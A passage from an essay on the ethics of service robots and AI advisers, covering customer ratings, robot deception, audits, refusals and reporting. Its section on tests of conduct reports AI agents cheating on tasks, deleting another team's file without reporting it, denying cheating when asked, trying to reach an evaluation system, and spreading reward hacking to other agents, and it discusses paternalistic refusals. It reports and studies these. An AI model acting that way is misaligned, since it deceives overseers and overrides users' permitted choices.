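Researchers then plot the equation as a surface, with E and P along the sides and the customer's response as the height. Along the line where P equals E, the robot is exactly as moral as the customer expected, and the slope at the middle of the scale is b₁ + b₂. A positive slope means that meeting high expectations pleases people more than meeting low ones. Along the line where P equals −E, expectation and experience diverge, and the curvature depends on b₃ − b₄ + b₅. If that sum is negative, the surface bends downwards, which can mean that customers dislike surprises in both directions, including a robot that turns out more moral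 than they expected.

A customer who expects a robot only to quote prices may not enjoy being asked whether she can afford a copper pan. Expectations also change with experience, so ordinary honesty may impress customers now but become the minimum they expect from a robot in a few years.

### From ratings to purchases

Of the research described here on how people respond to a robot's conduct, only Kegel's field experiments took place in real service settings. Films and vignettes make responses easier to compare because everyone sees the same robot. Söderlund's film was also believable: 228 of the 347 participants thought robots with such social abilities already existed. But a film ensures that everyone notices the robot's bad behaviour, while distracted shoppers may miss it and aren't told afterwards what the robot was doing.

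Robots that are scripted or secretly controlled by a person are also unrealistically reliable. Alex understood every question and answered without hesitation, so viewers had little reason to blame a malfunction. A customer whom a real robot has just misheard twice may blame its bad advice on the same fault. She would then be mistaking dishonesty for incompetence, and if people forgive incompetence more easily, they could tolerate more dishonesty from a clumsy robot than from a polished one.

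People's opinions of a robot are also an imperfect guide to their behaviour. Söderlund asked participants how much they would like to borrow the robot for a week, free of charge, which is an easier decision than buying a pan from a robot. Their answers had a correlation of 0.43 with their overall evaluation of the robot, so evaluations accounted for about 18% of the variation in willingness to borrow it. If that relationship were causal, a drop of 0.78 standard deviations in evaluation would reduce willingness by about a third of a standard deviation.

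Experiments that end after one encounter may underestimate how much a robot's conduct matters in the long run. When a robot recommends the cheaper of two pans to a customer with a small hob, she can't tell at the time that the advice is good. She finds out over the following months, and responds by coming back or telling her sister about the shop. If the robot sells her the expensive pan instead, the shop gets its money the same day, and any complaint comes later. A chain with robots in its stores could study this by comparing the robots' recommendations with its records of which pans were returned and which customers bought from it again.

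## When a robot seems ethical and is not

When a customer will need months to find out whether a robot's advice was good, she has to judge the robot on the day mostly by its manner. This can mislead her, because a robot may be courteous while wronging her, or seem obstructive while doing what it should.

### Courtesy that hides a wrong, and a refusal that looks like one

Suppose a hotel robot brings towels to a guest who is half dressed. It apologises and turns its head away, but the camera in its chest keeps filming because the hotel wants footage to train the next version. The turned head convinces the guest that nobody is looking, and she would praise the robot's tact.

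Robots that make no show of manners have also collected compromising pictures. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet, and that contract workers who labelled the pictures had shared some online. The maker, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to let the machines record. Nobody could have told from watching the machine where its pictures would go. Even people who know about the recording can overlook it, as Söderlund's viewers seem to have done when they rated Alex highly for respecting privacy.

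Users can just as easily think a robot has behaved badly when it has behaved ethically. Suppose a man carrying flowers asks a hotel's robot for his wife's room number. She has left him and has asked the hotel not to tell him where she is. The robot says it can't help, and it can't explain why, because mentioning her request would confirm that she is staying there. He gives the robot one star. She never learns that he asked, so she doesn't leave a good rating to offset his. If the hotel trained the robot on ratings like these, it would teach the robot to give out room numbers.

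### What principled talk is worth

A signal is something people can observe that is evidence of something they can't. Its value depends on how much more often honest robots produce it than dishonest ones. Suppose 100 shop robots advise honestly and another 100 steer customers towards more expensive goods. Ninety of the honest robots sound principled, but so do 80 of the others, because their makers also know what customers like to hear. When an inspector audits all 200, 95 of the honest robots pass, compared with 20 of the others.

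| What the customer learns | Honest robots that fit | Steering robots that fit | Chance that her robot is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| It sounds principled | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| It doesn't sound principled | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| It passed the audit | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| It failed the audit | 5 | 80 | 6% |

The last column shows what share of the robots that fit each description are honest. For principled talk, this is 90 ÷ (90 + 80), or about 53%. Hearing such talk should barely change the customer's mind, because it is almost as common among the other robots as among the honest ones. Its absence is slightly more informative, but she would still be wrong a third of the time if she assumed that every robot without it was dishonest.

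Hearing more principled talk from the same robot doesn't help users much in judging whether it is ethical, because a steering robot that sounds principled one day will probably sound principled the next. Language models make such talk even weaker evidence, because honest and dishonest shops can use the same model to write what their robots say. If steering and honest robots both sounded principled 90% of the time, the talk would not help users tell them apart.

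How much a second audit helps depends on why the 20 steering robots passed the first. If they passed by luck, only about four would pass again, and a robot that passed twice would have a 96% chance of being honest. But if they passed because their software detects inspectors, they would all pass again, and the chance would stay at about 82%. Volkswagen's diesel cars had similar software, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

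The customer also needs to know roughly how common steering is. If only 20 of the 200 robots were honest, 19 of them would pass the audit, along with 36 of the 180 steering robots. A robot that passed would have only a 35% chance of being honest.

### Three kinds of robot deception

Danaher argues that people should judge robots' moral status by their behaviour. He also distinguishes three kinds of robot deception, and *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* gives his definitions. In *external state deception*, the robot gives a misleading signal about the world outside it, such as a false claim that a pan is out of stock. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a feature or ability, such as a camera in its chest. In *superficial state deception*, it suggests that it has an ability or feeling it lacks.

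In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave 498 people one story each about a robot and asked what they thought of its behaviour.

| Kind of deception | What the robot does | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
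| Hidden state | Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday rental | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Superficial state | Tells a colleague in a shop that it will feel sore tomorrow, though it can't feel anything | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People could find a robot deceptive and still approve of what it did. They found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. When Rosero and colleagues asked people how they would justify what the robot did, most of those who read about Maria mentioned preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Only ten said that nothing could justify the lie, compared with fifty-eight who said this about the filming.

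The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so it can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of the motive. The lie was merciful, while the story gave no reason for the filming. A fairer comparison would include a lie told to sell something and a hidden sensor that detects when an old man has fallen. The shop robot's answer that the more expensive pan is better would be harder to classify, because it omits a fact about the pans and conceals how the robot ranks them.

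Participants also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. About three-quarters of those who read about Maria or the sore robot named nobody else. For the filming, only 32 of 161 people named nobody else, while 111 blamed the owner or manager of the rental and 16 blamed the robot's programmer or creator. The paper's abstract attributes the hidden recording mainly to designers, but most participants blamed the deployer. That is encouraging for anyone who worries that firms could use robots to avoid blame, at least once people find out about the camera.

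### Whether a humanlike design deceives people

A robot with a face and a sympathetic voice may suggest feelings it doesn't have, even if everything it says is true. Researchers disagree about whether this is deception, and *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) describes both sides. Van Wynsberghe argues that a robot can't take part in a truly reciprocal relationship, so if it appears to return a person's kindness, the relationship rests on deception. Sparrow and Sparrow think a relationship is meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern. Many roboticists, however, see people's habit of attributing human qualities to machines as useful, because a robot that looks towards the speaker and nods is easier to deal with than a box.

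*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes *partial deception*, in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still empathise with it or hesitate to hurt it. This challenges the defence that humanlike robots fool nobody because customers know they are machines. Coeckelbergh's comparison with film characters doesn't fully answer the challenge, because audiences choose to go along with a film, whereas people often don't notice a machine's effect on them. If this is right, a badge saying "I am a robot" would correct a customer's belief but would not remove her reluctance to disappoint the robot.

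Other defenders, including Danaher, think a robot's display of emotion need not be deceptive if the robot is consistent, shows the emotion in suitable situations and its design gives people accurate expectations of what it can do. This seems a better test than whether the robot has feelings. A robot that looks worried when a customer reaches for a hot pan correctly warns her of danger. The same look would mislead her if she were reaching for the cheaper of two pans, whether or not the robot had any internal state like worry.

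Most of the people Rosero and colleagues surveyed seem closer to the critics, since on average they disapproved of the robot that complained of being sore. But the complaint led a colleague to stop the robot working and find someone else to carry the couch, so people may have objected to its effect on her rather than to the pretence. Readers of this story were no more likely than readers of the other two to be unsure whether the robot was deceptive, although Rosero and colleagues had expected them to be because researchers are so divided.

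Humanlike design can also encourage people to rely on a robot for things its maker won't take responsibility for. Nyholm et al. give the example of a care robot whose maker says it can look after an old woman, including by advising her what to wear for the weather. The robot's manner encourages her to trust it as she would a human carer, but its advice is wrong and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to the small print, where it denies all blame and tells people to use the robot at their own risk.

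### Ratings of moral advice from language models

If principled talk is a weak signal of ethical behaviour, it matters how much people like it. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' moral Turing test preferred GPT-4's answers to humans', which is some early evidence that people do like it. But the comparison was a modest one, because the human answers were the best of those written by undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. GPT-4's answers were also somewhat longer on average. Aharoni and colleagues warned that people might uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from AI.

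In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than his. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites this work as evidence that people may see language models as credible sources of moral reasoning. A newer study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, links trust to the quality of the advice and to whether people know its source.

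In those comparisons, people read finished pieces of advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied live conversations about a real decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, while others decided without discussing it.

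People rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by almost one standard deviation, although they all knew it was an AI. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and gave more facts and reasons. It was also much more agreeable, endorsing the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who found their adviser more agreeable, whether human or AI, also tended to find that adviser less manipulative.

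That last result gives reason to doubt that customers will notice when a robot manipulates them. If a customer is already leaning towards the more expensive pan, the robot only has to agree with her, and she will probably think it less manipulative than a robot that argued for the cheaper one.

The experiment also shows that a model's stated principles may reveal little about its advice. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Testing the model with only the direct question would have greatly overestimated how much it would advise people to give.

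The advice made no detectable difference to how much people gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. This counts against the fear that anyone who trusts a machine will do what it suggests. But nobody had told the model to push donations in either direction, whereas a retailer may give its robot a sales target. The model and the human advisers also suggested similar amounts, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have followed the model if it had suggested an unusual amount.

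The trust a robot earns on small matters may help it mislead people later. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a record of helpful advice made language models more persuasive but did not do the same for human persuaders. It also reports that arguing for the truth gave human persuaders a clearer advantage than it gave the models. A robot could therefore give a customer good advice about kitchen utensils for a year, then use her trust to sell her an unsuitable pan. She would be misled even though she had judged its earlier advice correctly.

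### Home robots with a person behind them

Some home robots now come with a remote operator, like the hidden person in a Wizard of Oz experiment, except that the buyer knows. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When NEO can't do a chore alone, the owner can let a 1X employee see through its cameras and control its body. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it at the time, and an operator controlled it for every task she saw. 1X said operators could connect only with the owner's permission, and owners could put rooms off limits and have the software blur people.

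These safeguards protect the owner better than anyone else in the house. The owner has agreed to let a stranger see inside the home, but a plumber, a cleaner or a friend's child hasn't, and may assume that nobody is operating the robot. By Danaher's definitions, a robot that gave visitors no sign of its operator would practise hidden state deception on them without deceiving its owner. The EU's rule that people must know when they are dealing with AI addresses the opposite mistake, which is taking a machine for a person.

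A remote operator also makes the robot's conduct harder to interpret. Suppose an operator notices a pill on the floor near a toddler and uses the robot to pick it up. Impressed by the robot's judgment, the family leaves the child with it the next day, when it is running on its own software, which has not been trained to recognize pills. They believed the robot was ethical because they had seen it behave well, but the operator had made the decision. A family can also blame the robot for an operator's bad conduct, for example by concluding that the robot is nosy when an operator lingers over a bank statement.

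The robot could use a light or a spoken notice to alert everyone in the room when a person takes over, and a log could record it. Without these, a family could see the robot behave well in the kitchen for a year and still not know whether to trust the machine or its human operators.

### What tests of conduct measure

Independent testers have begun to publish how AI models behave when they are not being rated on politeness. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often software agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes fooling the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that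 another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All of these models can write well about honesty, so the test shows differences between them that conversation might not. The margins of error are too wide to separate models with similar rates. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives the plausible range as 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

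Asking an AI model whether it cheated is much less reliable than checking what it did. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed how models behaved in its cybersecurity tests, where the rules limited what they could attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time. The models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. A customer who asks a shop robot whether it has put the shop's profits first should therefore give the robot's answer little weight, unless someone has checked such answers against the robot's records.

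Other tests are closer to customer service. Gray Swan also measures sycophancy and "dark patterns", which are ways of manipulating people into choices. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) reports on 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%.

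The ten models differed less in desirable behaviour, where the gap between the best and worst was 15.9 percentage points, than in avoiding undesirable behaviour, where it was 38.6. If robots are similar, customers may be paying attention to the wrong behaviour, since helpfulness is easy to notice and harm often isn't. However, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so a firm could probably find a combination that made its model look good.

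### Why the results carry over to robots only in part

The cheating test measures how faithfully a model carries out its task, but a shop can set a dishonest task. A robot that ranks pans by profit on the shop's instructions is carrying out its task, and a model that never cheats might steer customers more dependably than one that often cheats. The model's score would reassure the woman with the small hob only if she also knew what the shop had asked it to do.

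A robot also has to perceive the world and act on it, and the models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested did worse at this than in their written answers. Gray Swan's agents work with files and software, where boundaries are usually easier to identify than the limits of someone's privacy in a bedroom. The company that builds a robot may also choose a smaller, faster model than the one that scored well.

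An agent's behaviour can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Shop robots in a chain might similarly learn from each other's sales records. If one robot met its target by falsely telling customers that the last pan was about to sell out, a laboratory test of a single robot would not show whether the others copied it. Vaid studied software agents, so the percentages may not apply to shop robots, but the result is a good reason to test robots in groups.

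Tests are open to cheating. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, which a faulty set-up had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that this problem may grow as models get better at finding new ways to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Inspectors of shop robots would need a similar precaution, and could simply send ordinary-looking people without announcing the visit.

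### Evidence a user could rely on

The best evidence of honest advice would come from sending test shoppers to the robots in the shops, with the same software, instructions and sales targets that real customers face. The test shoppers would need to know which pan suited each story they told, and a small bias would show up only with enough shoppers. Someone other than the retailer should choose the inspector and publish the failures. If a retailer publishes only the audits its robots passed, the evidence is much weaker, because it may have commissioned others that they failed.

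Customers can also learn about a shop's honesty from promises that would be expensive for a dishonest shop to keep. Suppose a shop offers to take back any pan its robot recommended, used or not, for 60 days. An honest shop expects few returns, while one that steers people towards unsuitable pans expects many. If 90% of honest shops and 30% of steering ones made the offer, a customer who initially thought the shop was 50% likely to be honest could raise that estimate to 75% on seeing it. She would learn far less from the robot's tone, and she wouldn't need an inspector. The offer is a useful sign of honesty only if customers notice when a pan is wrong for them and bother to return it.

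A physical barrier protects privacy better than either. A cover over the camera lens works whether the robot's software, a remote operator or a hacker is in control, and the guest can see that it is closed. It doesn't block sound, so the microphone would need a hardware switch.

A shopper's own questions can help her catch an incompetent robot. She can ask about a pan she already owns, or describe a small hob and then a large one to see whether the advice changes. If the robot fails these tests, it is probably not worth listening to. A robot that passes may still favour the shop when two pans both seem suitable, which is where a careful but dishonest retailer would hide the bias.

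All of this evidence goes out of date. A retailer can change the ranking overnight, so auditors should report which software version they tested, and someone should test the robots again after each update.

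## Robots that refuse, correct or judge their users

So far, we have treated the woman buying a pan as someone a robot might wrong. But customers also act unethically, or ask robots to do so for them, and a robot that behaves well will then have to disappoint the person it serves.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples of robots refusing their users' requests. A robot guide dog stays put when its blind owner tells it to go, because it isn't safe. A nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. A robot taxi won't make an illegal U-turn even if nobody is watching, and a household robot refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic.

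The guide dog's refusal is easier to justify than the refusal to provide a beer. The guide dog's owner wants to cross the road safely, so the robot is doing what she would choose if she could see the traffic. The man who wants a beer may know exactly what it will do to him and want it anyway, so the robot is overriding his choice about his own life.

### Condemning a colleague in the office

*The service robot may watch you when you do bad things* (Söderlund, 2021), a post for the Finnish business school Hanken, describes two experiments in which a human breaks a norm, whereas the robot broke one in the experiment with the manager's private remarks. In the first film, an office worker tells a robot that he is preparing a presentation on sales strategy, but he is watching pornography on his laptop. In the second, he is about to take an apple in the office kitchen when he coughs heavily over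 the whole bowl of fruit. Each film has one version in which the robot doesn't understand that he has done anything wrong and another in which it condemns him.

People who saw the condemning robot rated both it and its service more highly. Söderlund had thought they might find it eerie, but they may be less wary of perceptive robots than he feared. In *Service robots with (perceived) theory of mind* (Söderlund, 2022), he reports that a home robot that seemed better at working out what people were thinking got higher ratings for service and did not seem any creepier.

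But the condemning robot both noticed the misconduct and objected to it, while the other robot did neither. Viewers may have been impressed that the robot was clever enough to notice. A third version, in which the robot notices and offers to wash the fruit without objecting, would help to separate the effect of noticing from the effect of objecting.

Söderlund's 2026 study of robots as moral judges suggests another explanation. Participants rated a robot more highly the more closely its judgment of someone's behaviour matched their own. Söderlund attributed this to participants finding the robot more moral and trusting it more.

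Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to cough over fruit that other people will eat, so the condemning robot agreed with almost every viewer. Viewers may have rated it higher because they shared its opinion. A researcher could test this by having the robot condemn something most viewers accept, such as taking a second apple. If viewers then rated it lower than a robot that said nothing, they would be rewarding agreement more than moral awareness.

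Agreement still has some value as evidence that a robot is right, because a robot that agrees with people about coughing on food probably is. It is weaker evidence when people have something to gain. Suppose 70 of every 100 supermarket customers think it harmless to eat a few grapes before they are weighed at the till. A robot that condones this will please those 70 and annoy the other 30, whether or not it is harmless. Questionnaires about perceived robot morality may also partly measure how closely a robot's opinions match the respondent's own.

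### How to refuse

The models in the RoboHarm test seldom refused even dangerous orders, and the wording of a refusal matters only if the robot refuses. But a robot that would never carry out an immoral order can still seem willing to do so.

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) showed 80 Americans one of two films about a robot in an office. A man arrives first, says he deserves a bonus, and asks the robot to steal the cash box. In one film, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. Its rules forbid stealing, but it is programmed to clarify a request before checking whether the action is allowed. People usually ask such a question only if the answer matters, so the question implies that the robot would steal at least one of the boxes.

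In the other version, the robot says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Viewers found this robot more intelligent and its answer more appropriate. They were less inclined to think the robot considered the theft permissible, and they rated the theft as less permissible themselves. Their own ratings were about 19 times as likely under the hypothesis that the refusal made the theft seem less permissible as under the hypothesis that it made no difference.

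The experiment had no control group that judged the theft without hearing either answer, so its results don't show whether the robot's refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or its clarifying question weakened it. Earlier studies by the same researchers suggest that the question explains at least part of the difference, because people found immoral actions more permissible after a robot had asked for clarification.

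Jackson and Williams's software simulates each possible meaning of an ambiguous request before the robot answers. If only one meaning is acceptable, the robot says it is assuming that one and acts on it. If several are acceptable, it asks only about those. If none is acceptable, it explains why. For example, when someone asks for "the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile to move, the robot says so and gets the other.

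The request in the film was easy to recognise as wrong because the man used the word "steal". A customer who asks a shop robot to put a sale sticker on "that pan" is unlikely to describe the request as fraud. The robot would have to recognise the fraud itself to know not to ask which pan the customer meant.

Once a robot refuses, it also has to decide how blunt to be. Jackson and Williams cite earlier work in which people could like a robot less if the politeness of its refusal didn't suit the seriousness of the request. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, compared four styles of refusal. In their story, Sam and Riley are building circuits with a robot. When Sam leaves the room, Riley makes one of four requests, which involve tampering with the codes for collecting their pay, cheating on the task, bullying Sam or playing a prank. Two hundred people, mostly North Americans,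 each watched four short films and rated the robot's replies from 1 to 7:

| Style of refusal | Harshness | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Direct but formal, with apologies or references to rules | 2.25 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Informal, as a member of the team | 3.18 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Hinting | 3.13 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

The formal refusal seemed the most polite and appropriate, and about as effective as the blunt one. Hints, which people often use to spare each other embarrassment, did badly. One participant summed up the robot's reply as "dang wow u really asked that huh" and wondered how a teammate could tell whether that meant yes or no.

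Mott and colleagues recommend blunt refusals when a request has material consequences, such as lost pay, and formal ones when it would hurt someone's feelings. Their participants' ratings give little support for switching between the two styles, because preferences didn't clearly depend on what Riley had asked for. A shop in North America could reasonably start with the formal style for all refusals. Politeness varies between cultures, so a shop elsewhere would have to test that style again.

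A robot can also soften a refusal by offering an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people to rate robots' responses to unsafe orders, such as a supervisor's order to lift a crate that is too heavy for the robot. Participants rated refusals that offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley, as the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed worry as the most empathic. Offering an alternative works best when the person has a legitimate purpose, such as moving the crate. When the purpose itself is wrong, as with the man in the office who wants somebody else's money, the robot has no acceptable alternative to offer.

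Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to choose between complying, refusing, asking for clarification and suggesting something else. Removing the option to comply with high-risk orders eliminated unsafe compliance. Another safety method, which penalised violations during training, made the robots overcautious. Explaining refusals helped preserve the simulated users' trust, but the simulation calculated that trust using equations based on the ratings from the 54 people. So it isn't independent evidence that real users would keep trusting a robot that often refused them.

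The best tone may depend on the situation. In research reported by PsyPost, users' trust in a chatbot that made moral judgments depended less on whether it sounded warm or cold than on whether its manner seemed to suit the situation. Each user had only one short text conversation with the chatbot, so trust might develop differently with a robot that corrected them regularly.

### Robots as moral advisers

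A robot can also try to influence people before they act. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, reused the scenario of the runaway train in the coal mine. This time the repairman makes the decision, but first asks a human or robot assistant whether to sacrifice one miner to save four others.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the robot's blame at 5.3 when it advised against the sacrifice and 4.2 when it advised in favour. The human assistant's ratings were 3.4 and 3.3 respectively. People trusted either assistant more when it recommended saving the four. Whatever the advice, they trusted the robot's ethics and sincerity less than the human's, but they thought the robot more capable and reliable than the human when it recommended the sacrifice.

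These figures describe people who accept that a robot can deserve blame for its advice. Starr and colleagues recruited 555 participants and analysed about 300. Among those excluded were the 39% of participants reading about a robot who did not accept that it could be blamed.

In Malle and Scheutz's earlier experiments, people generally blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. So a robot that gains people's trust by recommending the sacrifice may also expose the repairman to more blame. Starr and colleagues warn that the advice people like best may not have the most ethical results.

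### Whether a robot's presence deters misconduct

A robot might prevent misconduct without saying anything, if people behave better when they feel that someone is present. In *Reducing deviant consumer behaviour with service robot guardians*, Dootson, Greer and colleagues (2023) asked 553 Americans about a scenario in which Sam withdraws cash and receives an extra $20 by mistake. Depending on the version, the money came from one of three cash machines, one of three humanlike robots or a human bank teller. Participants rated how likely Sam was to keep the extra $20, on a scale from 1 to 7.

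They expected Sam to be most tempted by the machines and least tempted by the teller, with the robots in between. Each extra point of perceived humanness, also rated on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.25-point drop in the likelihood of keeping the money. The most humanlike robot scored about two points higher for humanness than the plain cash machine, and the teller scored about one point higher than that robot. On this estimate, the likelihood would be about half a point lower with the robot than with the cash machine, and roughly another 0.3 points lower with the teller.

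Empathy and the perceived risk of punishment explained part of this pattern. The link between humanness and honesty disappeared among people who disliked robots more than most. Dootson and colleagues conclude that firms should count extra theft among the costs of replacing staff with robots. That seems sensible, but their participants were predicting what an imaginary person would do, so a shop would need its own stock records to estimate its losses.

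Feeling unobserved also has advantages. SERVSIG's *When robots feel less judging than humans* (2026) describes research in which people felt less judged by robots and were more willing to face situations they might otherwise avoid, including in healthcare. Someone too embarrassed to ask a pharmacist about an infection might ask a robot. A pharmacy could lose this benefit if its robot stared disapprovingly at customers to deter shoplifters.

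### Onlookers and the person corrected

Nearly everyone in these studies was an onlooker. Söderlund's participants watched a robot tell a man off for coughing on fruit, Mott and colleagues' watched Riley, and Dootson and colleagues' made guesses about Sam. Onlookers can easily side with the people who might have eaten the fruit, while the man who was told off may be worrying about who else heard. A shop that relied on onlookers' ratings would therefore not learn what a customer who walked out after being told off thought of its robot.

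Studies in which participants themselves had to decide whether to obey a robot have had mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews some of them. In one study, people obeyed a robot security guard more often if they found it more humanlike, but in several others, human likeness made no significant difference to compliance. People who had to do a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. In a separate study, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, perhaps because they didn't accept its authority to punish.

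Jackson and Williams used films because they could not ethically make participants request something they considered immoral. It might be possible to run a milder experiment in which a robot overpays participants by a small sum, then says nothing to those who keep it, politely asks for it back, or rebukes them. Other participants would watch. Researchers could compare how the overpaid participants and the observers rated the robot, and see who returned the money. They would have to explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

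### Whether a robot should report wrongdoing

Reporting misconduct is a bigger step for a robot than refusing to take part in it. The main argument for reporting is that it can prevent harm, especially when the robot is the only witness. For example, a resident with dementia may be unable to complain if a carer slaps her. A robot that saw this and didn't report it would leave her with the same carer the next day.

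To recognise misconduct, a robot has to observe people and usually remember what they did. Mott and colleagues argue that these abilities may themselves do harm, and that the risks may sometimes outweigh the benefits of having the robot respond at all. In an open question, they asked their 200 participants what else they would want to know about the robot. About 20 raised concerns about its data, including whether it would report people to their supervisors, and 16 were uneasy about how much power an organisation might give it over workers.

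Errors are another problem, because most people a robot observes are doing nothing wrong. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a day, ten of whom steal something. Its robot spots nine of the ten thieves and wrongly suspects only 2% of the honest customers. It still reports about 20 innocent people, more than two-thirds of the total. If a member of staff checks the recording before approaching anyone, most of these people may never know they were suspected. If the robot calls the police directly, the shop would probably lose many of its customers.

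A robot that reports its users also raises a question of loyalty. People let a household robot see things they would hide from a neighbour, partly because they think of it as theirs. If it reports illegal drug use, someone who has overdosed may hide this from the robot when they need it to call an ambulance. People object to some disclosures even when an employer asks for them. Hanken's *The human-to-robot service encounter (and robot-to-robot encounters)* describes an early Söderlund study in which a counsellor reveals an employee's confidences at a manager's request. Participants saw this as the same breach of privacy whether the counsellor was a robot or a human.

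Doctors and therapists face a similar conflict, and usually keep confidences unless someone is in serious danger. A household robot could follow a rule like this. It could refuse to take part in wrongdoing on fairly weak evidence, since a mistaken refusal often does little harm. It would need much better evidence to report anyone, and would do so only to prevent serious harm, preferably through a person who could check what it had seen. The maker should explain the rule to buyers beforehand, and visitors would need to know about it too.

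A shop robot owes a thief no loyalty, because it works for the shop. But the shop also decides whose misconduct the robot looks for. It could have the robot report a customer who steals a vegetable peeler but not a manager who changes the product ranking so that customers waste far more money on unsuitable pans. An honest retailer could send the robot's records of both kinds of misconduct to someone outside the store.

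## Whose ethics the robot should follow

If a shop's robot reports shoplifters but never a dishonest manager, the robot is following the shop's own ethics. The shop could instead have chosen the customer's values, the ethics of the job the robot does, the norms the public shares, or the judgment of ethicists. Every standard except the shop's own clearly favours the cheaper pan for the woman with the small hob, so in her case it matters little which of the others the robot follows. The standards differ on other requests, and on what the robot should do when the people around it want different things.

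### The user's own values

The best case for following the user comes from care at home. Misselhorn, in *Machine Ethics in Care*, draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people can think carefully about a moral question and still disagree, because the evidence is often complex, moral concepts are vague, and people weigh values in the light of their whole experience. Misselhorn infers that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right has special weight when a decision mainly affects the person making it. For example, an old man may prefer to risk lying on the floor for an hour after a fall rather than have a robot check on him every ten minutes.

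She proposes a care robot that acts as a *moral avatar*, an extension of its user's moral character. Interviews with older people would establish which values matter in care, starting from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's work on the capabilities people need to flourish. The robot would then ask its user about scenarios, such as what to do when someone hasn't moved for a while, and infer how the user ranks health, privacy and independence. It would keep adjusting this profile, and the user could overrule it at any time.

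A moral avatar differs from a robot that serves the user's interests as somebody else sees them. Misselhorn discusses the Utilibot, Christopher Cloos's design for a robot that would monitor its user's pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen and choose whatever action did most for the user's health and wellbeing. It might detect a heart attack early, but if the user hated being monitored, it would be acting against their values even though it was acting for their good.

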